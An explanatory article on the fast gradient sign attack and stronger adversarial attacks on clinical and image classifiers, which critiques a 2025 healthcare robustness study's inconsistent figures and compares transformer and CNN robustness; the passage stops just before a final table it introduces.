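# Transformer models under the fast gradient sign attack, and what the results mean for clinical decision support

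## How the fast gradient sign attack works

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters a machine-learning model's input to make the model give wrong answers. It raises or lowers every input value, such as the brightness of each pixel in a scan, by the same small amount, choosing the direction for each value that increases the model's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. To a person, the altered image often looks the same as the original.

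Clinical decision support software gives clinicians patient-specific diagnoses, risk scores or recommendations. *Multiple instance learning based classification of diabetic retinopathy in weakly-labeled widefield OCTA* (Matten, Scherer and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that scores wide scans of the retina's blood vessels for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. Other tools might use a discharge summary to estimate the chance that a patient returns to hospital within 30 days, or a ten-second electrocardiogram to flag atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Developers can build any of these tools on a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Researchers use the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to measure how far the accuracy of such models falls under attack. What that fall means for a hospital depends on how the attack works.

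### Classifier, loss and gradient

A classifier scores each possible answer for an input and returns the answer with the highest score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a yes-or-no question, a single score s is enough, and the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This probability is 0.5 when s is zero and rises with s.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one case. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true answer. If the model gives the true diagnosis a probability of 0.69, the loss is 0.37. At a probability of 0.45 the loss is 0.80, and near a probability of 1 it is close to zero.

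The gradient of the loss with respect to the input lists the rate at which the loss changes when each input value, such as a pixel, is raised slightly while the others stay fixed. Training uses a different gradient, the one with respect to the model's weights (the numbers it learns), to change the weights so that the loss falls. FGSM changes the input so that the loss rises, and leaves the weights fixed. Backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards through the model from the loss, computes both gradients.

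### How three architectures process an input

A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters across an image. At each position, a three-by-three-pixel filter, for example, multiplies the nine values under it by nine learned weights and adds the results. The weights stay the same at every position, so a filter that responds to the edge of a blood vessel does so wherever the edge appears. Each later layer applies its own filters to the previous layer's output, so numbers in deeper layers depend on wider regions of the original image. For an electrocardiogram, the filters slide along the time axis. The retina network of Matten and colleagues is a CNN that scores 100 squares of the scan separately and averages the three highest scores.

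A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence, such as the samples of a heart signal or a patient's hourly laboratory values, one step at a time. It keeps a running summary, called the state, and updates it at each step by combining it with the new value, using the same weights each time. The network computes the final scores from the state after the last step, so information from the first hour affects them only if it remains in the state through every later update. A common variant, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds gates that control how much of the old state each update keeps.

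A transformer works on all parts of its input at once. It first cuts the input into pieces: word fragments for a clinical note, short stretches for a signal, or square patches for an image. The image version is the vision transformer (ViT). Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, tested ViTs with patches 16 or 32 pixels wide; at the smaller size, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches. The model turns each piece into a vector that also encodes its position. In the next step, self-attention, it computes how similar each piece is to every piece, turns these similarities into weights that sum to one, and uses them to form a weighted average of vectors computed from all the pieces. A patch at the left edge can therefore affect a patch at the right edge in the first layer, whereas a CNN with small filters would need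 many layers. A small network then transforms each vector separately. Most of the ViTs that Mahmood and colleagues attacked perform these two steps, self-attention and the small network, 12 or 24 times.

FGSM only requires an architecture that lets backpropagation compute the gradient with respect to the input, and all of these designs do. The attack also requires inputs that can change by small amounts, such as pixels or voltages, so it can't perturb words in the same way.

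### The formula

The attack fits on one line:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input as a list of numbers, and x' is the altered input. L is the loss for x and its true answer, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of that loss with respect to x. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative, and 0 if it is zero. The factor ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make to any single input value. For images with 256 grey levels, researchers often write ε as a fraction of 255, so 4/255 lets each pixel change by up to four levels.

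The limit on the perturbation applies to each value separately, so an attacker has no reason to change any value by less than the maximum. A pixel with hardly any influence therefore changes as much as the most influential one.

A value of ε means little without knowing the scale of the input, so readers cannot directly compare values used on different scales. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a photograph classifier with an ε of 0.007, which matched the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used 0.25, a quarter of the way from black to white, and argued that this was fair because people can still read the digits. Matten and colleagues set ε to 0.1 for a network whose inputs they had rescaled to a standard deviation of one.

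### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas early guesses had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts every value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the score rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This equals ε·m·n for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. For fixed ε and m, the rise is proportional to the number of inputs, so in an image with many thousands of pixels, changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in the score.

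Suppose a linear model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 0.02. The model gives a patient a score of +0.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.69 for the true answer, "yes". The loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so all 1,000 changes together lower it by 1.0. The score drops from +0.8 to −0.2, the probability of "yes" drops from 0.69 to 0.45, and the model's answer changes to "no".

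Random noise of the same size typically moves the probability by less than one percentage point. If a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.02, the 1,000 contributions of 0.001 mostly cancel, and their typical sum is 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. With a hundred times as many inputs and the same weights and budget, the FGSM shift would grow a hundredfold, but the typical shift from noise would grow only tenfold. This is why a model can stay accurate on noisy scans and still fail under an attack that no one could see.

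For a model like this one, no change within the budget does more damage than the one FGSM makes. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this on logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability in the same way. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM raised to 99%. Deep networks are linear only in places, but the argument may extend to them because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. A deep network that classified all ten digits had an error rate of 89.4% under FGSM. A strongly nonlinear design, the radial basis function network, also misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%.

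In its strict form, this explanation requires an image and its FGSM version to lie in a region where the network is linear. Many networks are exactly linear only within small regions of the input space, and their slope changes at the borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test of whether the two images share one such region. The path between them crossed many regions, and FGSM directions tended to cross more than random directions did, which rules out the strict form. A looser form is still possible, because the loss can keep rising across many regions with different slopes, and FGSM clearly works. But the gradient at the starting point describes only the first region, so one long step based on it can overshoot or go in the wrong direction.

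### Stronger attacks, and what the attacker knows

The obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and look again after each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ))]

The step size α is smaller than ε, the attack recomputes the gradient at each new point xₜ, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treat both attacks as attempts to find the change within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. FGSM makes the attempt in one step and PGD in several. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025)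 attributes PGD's advantage over FGSM to the repeated steps and random starts, and notes that the advantage is largest on models trained to resist attack.

PGD can also fail, usually because of a poor step size or because the loss function stops giving useful gradients. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks meant to remove choices like step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it from two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a third gradient-based attack (FAB), and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers that proposed robust classifiers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the gap exceeded 10 percentage points.

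Gradient-based attacks all assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls this a very strong assumption but says it is made to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker, who can only send inputs and see outputs, can still attempt a transfer attack. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model, computes the attack on it, and uses the result on the real target. This often works, and Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation was that different models learn similar weights from similar data.

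Gradient masking can mislead even an attacker who has full access. It makes a vulnerable model look robust because the model's gradients are useless for finding the attack. Masking can arise when a model is so confident that the computer rounds the gradient of the cross-entropy loss to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the input unchanged. Croce and Hein found a published model in this state and measured its robustness much more accurately by dividing its scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. The warning signs they list include a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, a black-box attack that beats a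 white-box one, and a success rate that stays flat as the budget grows.

### Why one step gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test cases that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A hospital would like to know a stricter figure, the share of cases in which no change within the budget produces a wrong answer. An attack that finds such a change proves that the case fails this standard, but an attack that finds none may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the stricter figure, and adding attacks can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

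With FGSM the bound can be very loose. For 1,000 inputs there are 2^1,000 ways to change every input by plus or minus ε, and FGSM tries only one. That one is the worst case for a linear model, but it may be far from the worst for a deep network. Mahmood and colleagues attacked a large CNN trained on small photographs, with ε set to 0.031 (about 8/255). The CNN classified 85.2% of the images correctly under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD with the same ε.

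*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), which Goodfellow co-authored, tells researchers never to use FGSM as the only attack in an evaluation. It adds that FGSM was meant to demonstrate the linearity of neural networks, not to be a strong test. This point is no longer controversial, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) mentions as background that FGSM underestimates worst-case vulnerability.

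Medical work has been slower to take it up. Matten and colleagues tested their retina network with FGSM alone, on 30 images. Its accuracy stayed at 90%, while a comparison network's fell from 73% to 53%. They called their network robust against adversarial attacks and a potential decision support tool, but the test shows only that one step at one budget changed little on 30 scans. They also inferred that poor patient alignment would not affect the network, but misalignment shifts the whole picture, and an attack limited to small changes in each pixel does not test that.

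Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, used FGSM as the main gradient test in a security audit of models that predict breast cancer and deaths in intensive care. The audit also includes other kinds of attack, which is a strength. However, it takes its gradients from a surrogate model, so its FGSM test is a transfer attack, and some of the audited models had already been trained on FGSM examples. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a model with the same attack it was trained on, because the model can adapt to that attack and remain vulnerable to others.

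If FGSM lowers a model's accuracy, an attacker with the same access and the same limit on perturbation size can lower it at least that much, and a better attack could lower it further.

### Three ways to count the damage

Suppose a tool reads ten scans, and someone attacks each of them with FGSM.

| Invented scans | Answer before attack | Answer after FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | right | right |
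| 6 to 8 | right | wrong |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong |

Clean accuracy, the accuracy before any attack, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Robust accuracy, the accuracy under attack, is 5 out of 10, or 50%. The accuracy drop is the difference, 30 percentage points. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct cases that the attack turned wrong, which is 3 out of 8, or 37.5%.

Differences in the denominator can cause errors. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the success rate over the cases that the model classified correctly before the attack, as here, but practice varies. Counting all five wrong answers after the attack gives a success rate of 50%, but this includes two mistakes that the tool made without FGSM. Definitions of robust accuracy also vary. Mahmood and colleagues calculate it only over cases classified correctly before the attack, which would give the tool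 in the table a score of 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. Readers also have to check whether "a 30 percent drop" means 30 points or 30 percent of the clean accuracy, which for this tool would be 24 points.

When a model is tested with several attacks, robust accuracy can be calculated from the worst single attack or scan by scan. Suppose PGD makes the model misclassify scans 4 to 7 but not scan 8. The worse of the two attacks leaves four of the ten scans right, a robust accuracy of 40%. But an attacker can pick whichever method works on each scan, and the model gets only scans 1 to 3 right under both, so counting scan by scan gives 30%. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends the scan-by-scan count because the usual practice of reporting the worst single attack can hide a large part of the true error rate.

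Each of these figures also applies to only one value of ε. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against ε, increasing ε until accuracy reaches zero. If the curve levels off above zero, something is wrong with the attack.

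## The 2025 study that reports a 30 percent drop for clinical transformers

Soberano and Condes (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Healthcare*, report that a transformer reading clinical notes lost about 30 percent of its accuracy under FGSM. Both authors work at the State University of Northern Negros in the Philippines. They attacked four kinds of model, each on its own data: a CNN on 10,000 radiology images, an RNN on 5,000 electrocardiogram (ECG) sequences, a transformer on 8,000 anonymised clinical notes, and an autoencoder on 6,000 diagnostic scans. An autoencoder learns to compress and rebuild its input, and a scan it rebuilds badly may be abnormal.

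The study used three attacks, FGSM, PGD and JSMA, with five trials of each. According to the abstract, the CNN's accuracy fell from 92 percent to 40 percent under JSMA, the RNN's fell by 42 percent under PGD, and the transformer's fell by 30 percent under FGSM. The authors take the transformer result to mean that "any AI-assisted clinical decision-making process may not be trustworthy", and they want the US Food and Drug Administration to require adversarial testing. But their table shows a much smaller drop for the transformer.

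### What JSMA does

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. The attack pushes a model towards a wrong answer that the attacker chooses. It computes the Jacobian, a table of how fast the model's score for each answer changes as each input value changes. It then uses the Jacobian to build a saliency map, which ranks the input values by how much they would raise the score of the chosen answer and lower the others. The attack changes the top-ranked values, recomputes the map, and repeats until the model gives the chosen answer or the attack reaches its limit.

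FGSM changes nearly every input value slightly, while JSMA changes only a few, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) also notes. Papernot and colleagues used JSMA on images of handwritten digits and got the classifier to give the wrong answer they had chosen in 97% of cases, while changing about 4% of the pixels (roughly 32 of 784).

The JSMA budget therefore limits how many values change, while the FGSM and PGD budgets limit the size of the change. Soberano and Condes call JSMA the most potent attack on their CNN, but they state neither budget, and a larger one for FGSM or PGD might have reversed the order. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that JSMA is also slow on big images, and Soberano and Condes don't give the size of their radiology images. Nor do they explain how they ran JSMA on the RNN. The original method covers feedforward networks, which have no loops,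 so it needs some adaptation for an RNN.

### The text and the table disagree

The article includes a table of "success rates" for each attack. The last column below adds what the authors write in the text.

| Model | FGSM | PGD | JSMA | In the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN (radiology images) | 29 | 42 | 52 | 92% to 40% under JSMA |
| RNN (ECG) | 18 | 26 | 33 | 42 percent under PGD |
| Transformer (clinical notes) | 16 | 21 | 28 | about 30 percent under FGSM |
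| Autoencoder (scans) | 30 | 38 | not given | no figure |

The table's lowest number is 16, for the transformer under FGSM, but the text gives about 30 for the same result, with a 95% confidence interval of 28.7 to 31.6. None of the transformer's three entries in the table falls inside that interval. The text and table also disagree on the RNN under PGD. The table lists 26, while the text gives 42, which matches the table's entry for the CNN.

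No difference in definition seems to explain the gap between 16 and 30 percent. If 16 is a true attack success rate, counted over the notes the model first got right, the accuracy drop is at most 16 percentage points, because it equals the success rate multiplied by the clean accuracy. If 16 is instead a drop in percentage points and 30 percent is the same drop relative to clean accuracy, clean accuracy would be about 53%. But the study also reports a drop of nearly 30 percent under PGD, where the table has 21, and that would make the same model's clean accuracy about 70%.

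The entries are probably drops in percentage points, listed under the wrong heading. The CNN's entry of 52 is 92 minus 40, whereas the attack's success rate would be 52 out of 92, or 57%.

A slip in reading the table could explain both errors, since the RNN's 42 and the transformer's 30 each appear in the correct column but one row off. However, the confidence intervals the text gives for these figures do not match those in the neighbouring rows. The table looks somewhat more believable than the text because PGD does more damage than FGSM to every model in it, a pattern that Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for. The text gives the transformer nearly the same drop under both attacks. Only the underlying data could show which figure is right.

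The error rates for the radiology models are also hard to reconcile with the accuracy table. Soberano and Condes write that attacks raised the false negative rate (the share of diseased cases a model misses) by up to 18 percent and the false positive rate (the share of healthy cases it flags) by up to 12 percent. If the task is to tell diseased from healthy, the rise in total errors is a weighted average of these two rises, so accuracy can't fall by more than 18 points. The table shows the CNN's accuracy falling by 29, 42 and 52 points. Both sets of figures could be right if the task covered several diseases, because mistaking one disease for another would be a third kind of error, but the paper doesn't state how many possible answers the CNN chose between.

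### Defended models that beat unattacked ones

The 2025 study also tested four defences. Adversarial training trains the model on attacked examples, and randomized smoothing averages the model's answers over many noisy copies of the input. Lipschitz constraints limit how fast the output can change as the input changes. The fourth was deliberate gradient masking.

| Defence | Before attack | After attack | After defence | Reported gain | Gain over attacked accuracy |
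|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 75 | 62 | 89 | 14 | 27 |
| Gradient masking | 78 | 65 | 85 | 7 | 20 |
| Randomized smoothing | 73 | 59 | 88 | 15 | 29 |
| Lipschitz constraints | 80 | 68 | 90 | 10 | 22 |

The last column is calculated by subtraction and does not appear in the article. The article describes the gains as accuracy that the defences recovered after an attack, which would mean measuring from the attacked accuracy. For adversarial training, that is 89 minus 62, or 27 points. The article reports 14, which is 89 minus 75, where 75 is the accuracy before any attack. All four rows follow this pattern.

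Taken at face value, the "after defence" column shows that every defended model was more accurate than the same model with no attack and no defence. That would be remarkable, because defences usually reduce accuracy somewhat, and the study itself states that security improvements often reduce diagnostic performance. It also reports that no defence fully restored the baseline sensitivity and specificity, the shares of diseased and healthy cases a model gets right. In a two-answer task, accuracy is a weighted average of those two shares, so if both stayed below baseline, accuracy could not have risen above it. The column might instead show accuracy on unattacked inputs, but then it would not measure robustness.

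It is also unclear which model the defences protected, because the table of defences lists neither the model nor the attack. The starting accuracies range from 73% to 80%, so none matches the radiology CNN's 92%, and a fair comparison would start all four defences from the same model. The attacks in this table lowered accuracy by 12 to 14 points, less than any entry in the table of attacks. A hospital therefore can't use the 14 and 15 point gains to estimate how much of the transformer's lost accuracy a defence would recover.

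### An effect size that does not fit

The article's extensive statistical detail may make its figures look more reliable than they are. For the CNN under JSMA, it reports a Cohen's d of 3.21. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the results vary. The drop is 52 points and the table lists its standard deviation as 3, which gives a d of about 17.

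A d of 3.21 would require a standard deviation of about 16 points, which is strangely large for a model that averages 92%. The confidence interval in the text, 48.1 to 54.2 points, fits a standard deviation of about 2.5. Treating each image as a separate observation, scored right or wrong, gives a d of about 1.3, so that would not explain the 3.21 either.

Soberano and Condes report that all the drops were statistically significant, and conclude that their samples were large enough to "warrant the generalizability of the conclusions". Tests for significance check whether a drop could plausibly be due to chance, but FGSM is designed to raise a model's error, so few people would have expected no drop. Five trials can show that a result repeats on the same data, but not that a different transformer or another hospital's notes would give a similar number.

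### Architecture and task change together

Even if every figure were correct, the study could not rank the architectures, because it used the CNN only on radiology images, the RNN only on ECGs and the transformer only on notes. The transformer may lose fewer points than the CNN because of its architecture, but the cause may equally be the data, the number of possible answers, the amount of training or the difficulty of the task. For example, if the notes state the diagnosis outright, a model might be so confident that a small change rarely alters its answer, and a CNN given the same notes might do just as well.

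The attacks aren't equal across the models either. A change of 0.01 means something different for the brightness of a pixel, the voltage of a heart signal and a number that represents a word. The authors don't say whether they used the same ε for all three, but doing so would not make the test fair.

The results do not show that transformers are highly vulnerable, as the text could suggest, or that they are the safest of the four, as the table could suggest. A proper comparison changes only the architecture and keeps the data, task and perturbation budget fixed. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) sets out to do this for one diagnosis task, and other researchers have done it with everyday photographs.

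### A drop without a budget

The 2025 study includes ε in its formula for FGSM but never gives its value, which alone makes the 30 percent (or the 16) nearly impossible to interpret. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) shows how much the drop in accuracy can depend on ε. It tested one diagnostic CNN, a DenseNet121, on 150 cases with a fast gradient attack. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 62.0% at an ε of 0.021, to 43.3% at 0.150 and to 34.7% at 0.300, where guessing would score 33.3%. The same model therefore lost 27, 46 or 55 points, depending on the ε chosen. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) criticizes success rates in medical imaging on the same grounds, because they record whether an attack worked but not how strong it had to be.

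Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy against an attacker with full white-box access who can change each value by at most 0.031. Other researchers can test such a claim and refute it with a better attack. Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, list every setting of the attack, and release the code and trained model. Soberano and Condes give a clean accuracy for the CNN and use attacks stronger than FGSM. But they name no specific model or dataset and link to no code, and neither the text nor the tables give a clean accuracy for the transformer. They also say that adversarial inputs transferred between models trained on separate datasets, but they give no figure.

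A more basic problem with the transformer result is that the study doesn't specify how the attack was applied to text. A change of 0.01 can't be added to a word such as "pneumonia". An experimenter could add it to the vectors that represent the words inside the model, but someone who can only edit the note could not. The experimenter could instead use the gradient to choose which words to replace, but that is a different attack with a different kind of budget. The study also doesn't specify what the transformer was meant to classify about each note. It claims that the result casts doubt on "AI-generated medical records", but classification accuracy doesn't measure how well a model writes notes.

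The study's limitations add to the uncertainty. According to its list of limitations, the study rests primarily on "theoretical models and simulated success rates" and not on data from real patients. But the article also describes anonymised clinical notes and ECGs from open clinical repositories, which sound like patient data. "Simulated" may only mean that the researchers ran the attacks on a computer and not in a hospital, or it may mean that some of the success rates came from a simulation and not from attacking trained models. The article doesn't make clear which, and under the second reading the figures would not be measurements.

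### How the figure has travelled, and what it can support

In August 2026, the International Journal of Statistics in Medical Research had no correction notice on its page for *Adversarial Machine Learning in Healthcare*, and its article feed for January to June 2026 lists no correction or reply. The journal has hosted two versions of the PDF. The later one fixes the spelling of an author's first name, but both versions give the transformer's figures as 30 and 16.

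The headline figures have also reached the people who buy and secure hospital software. Censinet's *adversarial ai threat actors targeting healthcare machine learning*, a web page from a company that sells risk-management tools to healthcare organisations, says that the study "demonstrated the impact of these attacks" and repeats the fall from 92 to 40 percent, the 42 percent and the 30 percent. It mentions neither the table nor the study's caveat about simulated success rates, so a hospital security officer who read only that page would have no reason to doubt the numbers.

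The article can still support a few modest statements. It reports lower accuracy for every model under every attack for which it gives a result, as expected from earlier work on adversarial examples. It also shows how a medical paper can report robustness without the details needed to test the result. It doesn't provide enough evidence to estimate how far a clinical transformer's accuracy falls under FGSM, or to claim that transformers are more or less robust than CNNs. Anyone who quotes the 30 percent should also give the table's 16 and mention that the article reports no ε for either figure.

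## Transformers and CNNs compared on everyday photographs

With everyday photographs, researchers can train a transformer and a CNN on the same images for the same task, which Soberano and Condes could not do. Several groups made this comparison in 2021, soon after the first vision transformers appeared, and disagreed about which kind of model was more robust. Most used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. Some also used CIFAR-10, which has ten categories and images only 32 pixels wide. Their CNNs were mostly ResNets, a long-established family whose names usually give the number of layers. ViTs come in small, base and large versions (ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L), and the number after the letter is the patch width in pixels.

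### Early results pointed in different directions

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) concluded in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* that ViTs are more robust than CNNs. They downloaded already trained models and attacked each one on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Under AutoAttack with an ε of 0.001, ViT-S/16 kept 48.1% accuracy and ViT-B/16 kept 39.8%, while a ResNet-50 variant kept 13.2% and the best CNN 21.6%. At 0.003, the three standard ViTs kept between 5% and 9%, and no CNN kept more than 0.6%. At 0.01, accuracy was essentially zero in both groups.

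These budgets are tiny. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to record. Not every transformer had this lead over the CNNs. The base version of Swin, which computes self-attention only inside small windows of the image, kept 2.4% at a budget of 0.001, less than any CNN in the study.

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) attacked ViTs and ResNets that had been pretrained on general collections of 1.3 million, 12.8 million or about 300 million images before their final training on ImageNet. They used FGSM and an eight-step PGD, with each PGD step an eighth of a grey level. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to one full grey level.

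With the smallest collection, ViTs did better than ResNets of equal size, by a wider margin under PGD than under FGSM. With the middle one, ImageNet-21k, ResNets did better under FGSM and ViTs did better under PGD, although the models, photographs and attack budget were the same. With the largest, accuracy under FGSM mostly rose with model size, while the gains under PGD shrank above about 300 million weights. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suspected that the layer that turns patches into vectors makes ViTs look worse under a one-step attack.

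*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) tested models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that all of them classified correctly. Under FGSM, ResNet-50 was more robust than ViT-S and ViT-B but less robust than ViT-L. Under PGD, ViT-S was the most robust model. The abstract states that ViTs are more robust than CNNs, which is hard to reconcile with ResNet-50 beating ViT-B under both attacks.

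### FGSM separates models that stronger attacks break equally

Mahmood and colleagues allowed much larger perturbations, and the differences between architectures almost disappeared. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 0.031, about eight grey levels. APGD is one of the self-adjusting versions of PGD in AutoAttack. The BiT models are large ResNets that, like these ViTs, were pretrained on a much larger dataset. Each of the three attack columns covers 1,000 photographs, all of which the model classified correctly before the attack.

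| Model | Type | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | APGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | transformer | 98.6 | 37.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B-16 | transformer | 98.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L-16 | transformer | 99.1 | 56.3 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT-R50 | hybrid | 98.6 | 40.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| BiT-M-R50x1 | CNN | 97.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | CNN | 98.7 | 85.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-56 | CNN | 92.8 | 23.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
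| ResNet-164 | CNN | 93.8 | 29.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

FGSM results alone could suggest that either transformers or CNNs are safer, depending on which models are compared. The transformer ViT-L-16 beats the CNN ResNet-56 by 33 points, but another CNN, BiT-M-R101x3, beats ViT-L-16 by 29. None of the three keeps more than 1.2% accuracy under PGD, and all fall to zero under APGD, so their FGSM ranking does not show which would better withstand stronger attacks.

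The pattern was the same on ImageNet, where Mahmood and colleagues doubled the maximum perturbation to 0.062. Accuracy under FGSM ranged from 11.8% for ResNet-50 to 60.9% for the largest BiT model, with the ViTs between 23.1% and 29.8%. PGD reduced the accuracy of all seven models to 0.0%.

When a medical paper compares architectures with FGSM alone, a gap of 20 or 30 points may not reflect a real difference between them, because it might disappear under an attack that takes a few more steps. Testing more images wouldn't make the ranking reliable, since the problem is the attack.

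When an attack budget is large enough to reduce every undefended model to zero accuracy, the experiment cannot show which model would have better resisted smaller changes. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, used different budgets to explain why Mahmood and colleagues' results conflicted with another benchmark, which had found transformers more robust. Like Carlini and colleagues, they recommend plotting accuracy over a range of budgets. Different budgets would also reconcile Mahmood and colleagues' results with those of Shao and colleagues, since ViTs can be more accurate than CNNs at a budget of a quarter of a grey level, even if both have fallen to zero accuracy by eight grey levels.

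### A matched test of DeiT-S and ResNet-50

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that earlier comparisons were unfair because they set ResNet-50, with about 25 million weights, against ViT-B, with about 86 million, and the two had been trained on different data under different schedules. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small ViT with about 22 million weights, and trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 passes through the data. Clean accuracy was almost identical, at 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50.

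In Bai and colleagues' study, AutoAttack at a very small budget of 0.001 left DeiT-S with 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 17.8%, a lead of about 4 points for the transformer. Shao and colleagues' downloaded DeiT-S had led their ResNet-50 variant by 17 points at the same budget, and those two models were also similar in size. The smaller gap suggests that training had produced much of that 17-point lead, though the two studies didn't use exactly the same CNN or number of photographs. At 4/255, a standard budget for ImageNet, both of Bai and colleagues' models fell to 0%.

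They then repeated the test with adversarial training. ResNet-50 worked with the default setup, but DeiT-S reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. Transformers normally need strong data augmentation, which randomly distorts and blends the training pictures, but combining it with attacks made the examples too hard to learn. Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes through the training data raised DeiT-S's accuracy to about 44%.

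| Adversarially trained model | Activation function | Clean accuracy (%) | 100-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

DeiT-S beats ResNet-50 with ReLU by 9 points under AutoAttack (first and last rows), but switching ResNet-50's activation function to GELU closes the gap (middle row), so self-attention does not explain it. An activation function is the simple curve a network applies to each number between layers. ReLU, the usual choice in CNNs, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone, so its slope jumps at zero. GELU, the usual choice in transformers, follows a similar curve without the corner. Bai and colleagues argue that the jump in ReLU's slope weakens adversarial training.

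The pattern was similar under a quite different attack, which pastes textured patches over up to a tenth of the picture. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. ResNet-50 reached 52.4% when it was trained with two of DeiT-S's augmentation methods.

The two models were not perfectly matched, because they kept different optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights). Each did badly with the other's. DeiT-S lost 8.4 points under 100-step PGD when it used the CNN recipe, and ResNet-50's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser. Shao and colleagues defend their use of separately tuned models because a common recipe may suit one architecture and handicap the other. Both approaches are reasonable, but they suit different questions. A hospital choosing between two finished products wants to know which holds up better, whatever the reason.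 Anyone who claims that transformers as such are safer has to rule out the training recipe as the cause first.

### Robust models in 2026

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examines whether adversarially trained models sort pictures as people do. The table below shows its figures for four such ImageNet models, which were incidental to that question. The models are several years old and come from the benchmark of Liu and colleagues. ConvNeXt is a CNN redesigned with features borrowed from transformers. The attack is AutoAttack at 4/255, on 1,000 photographs.

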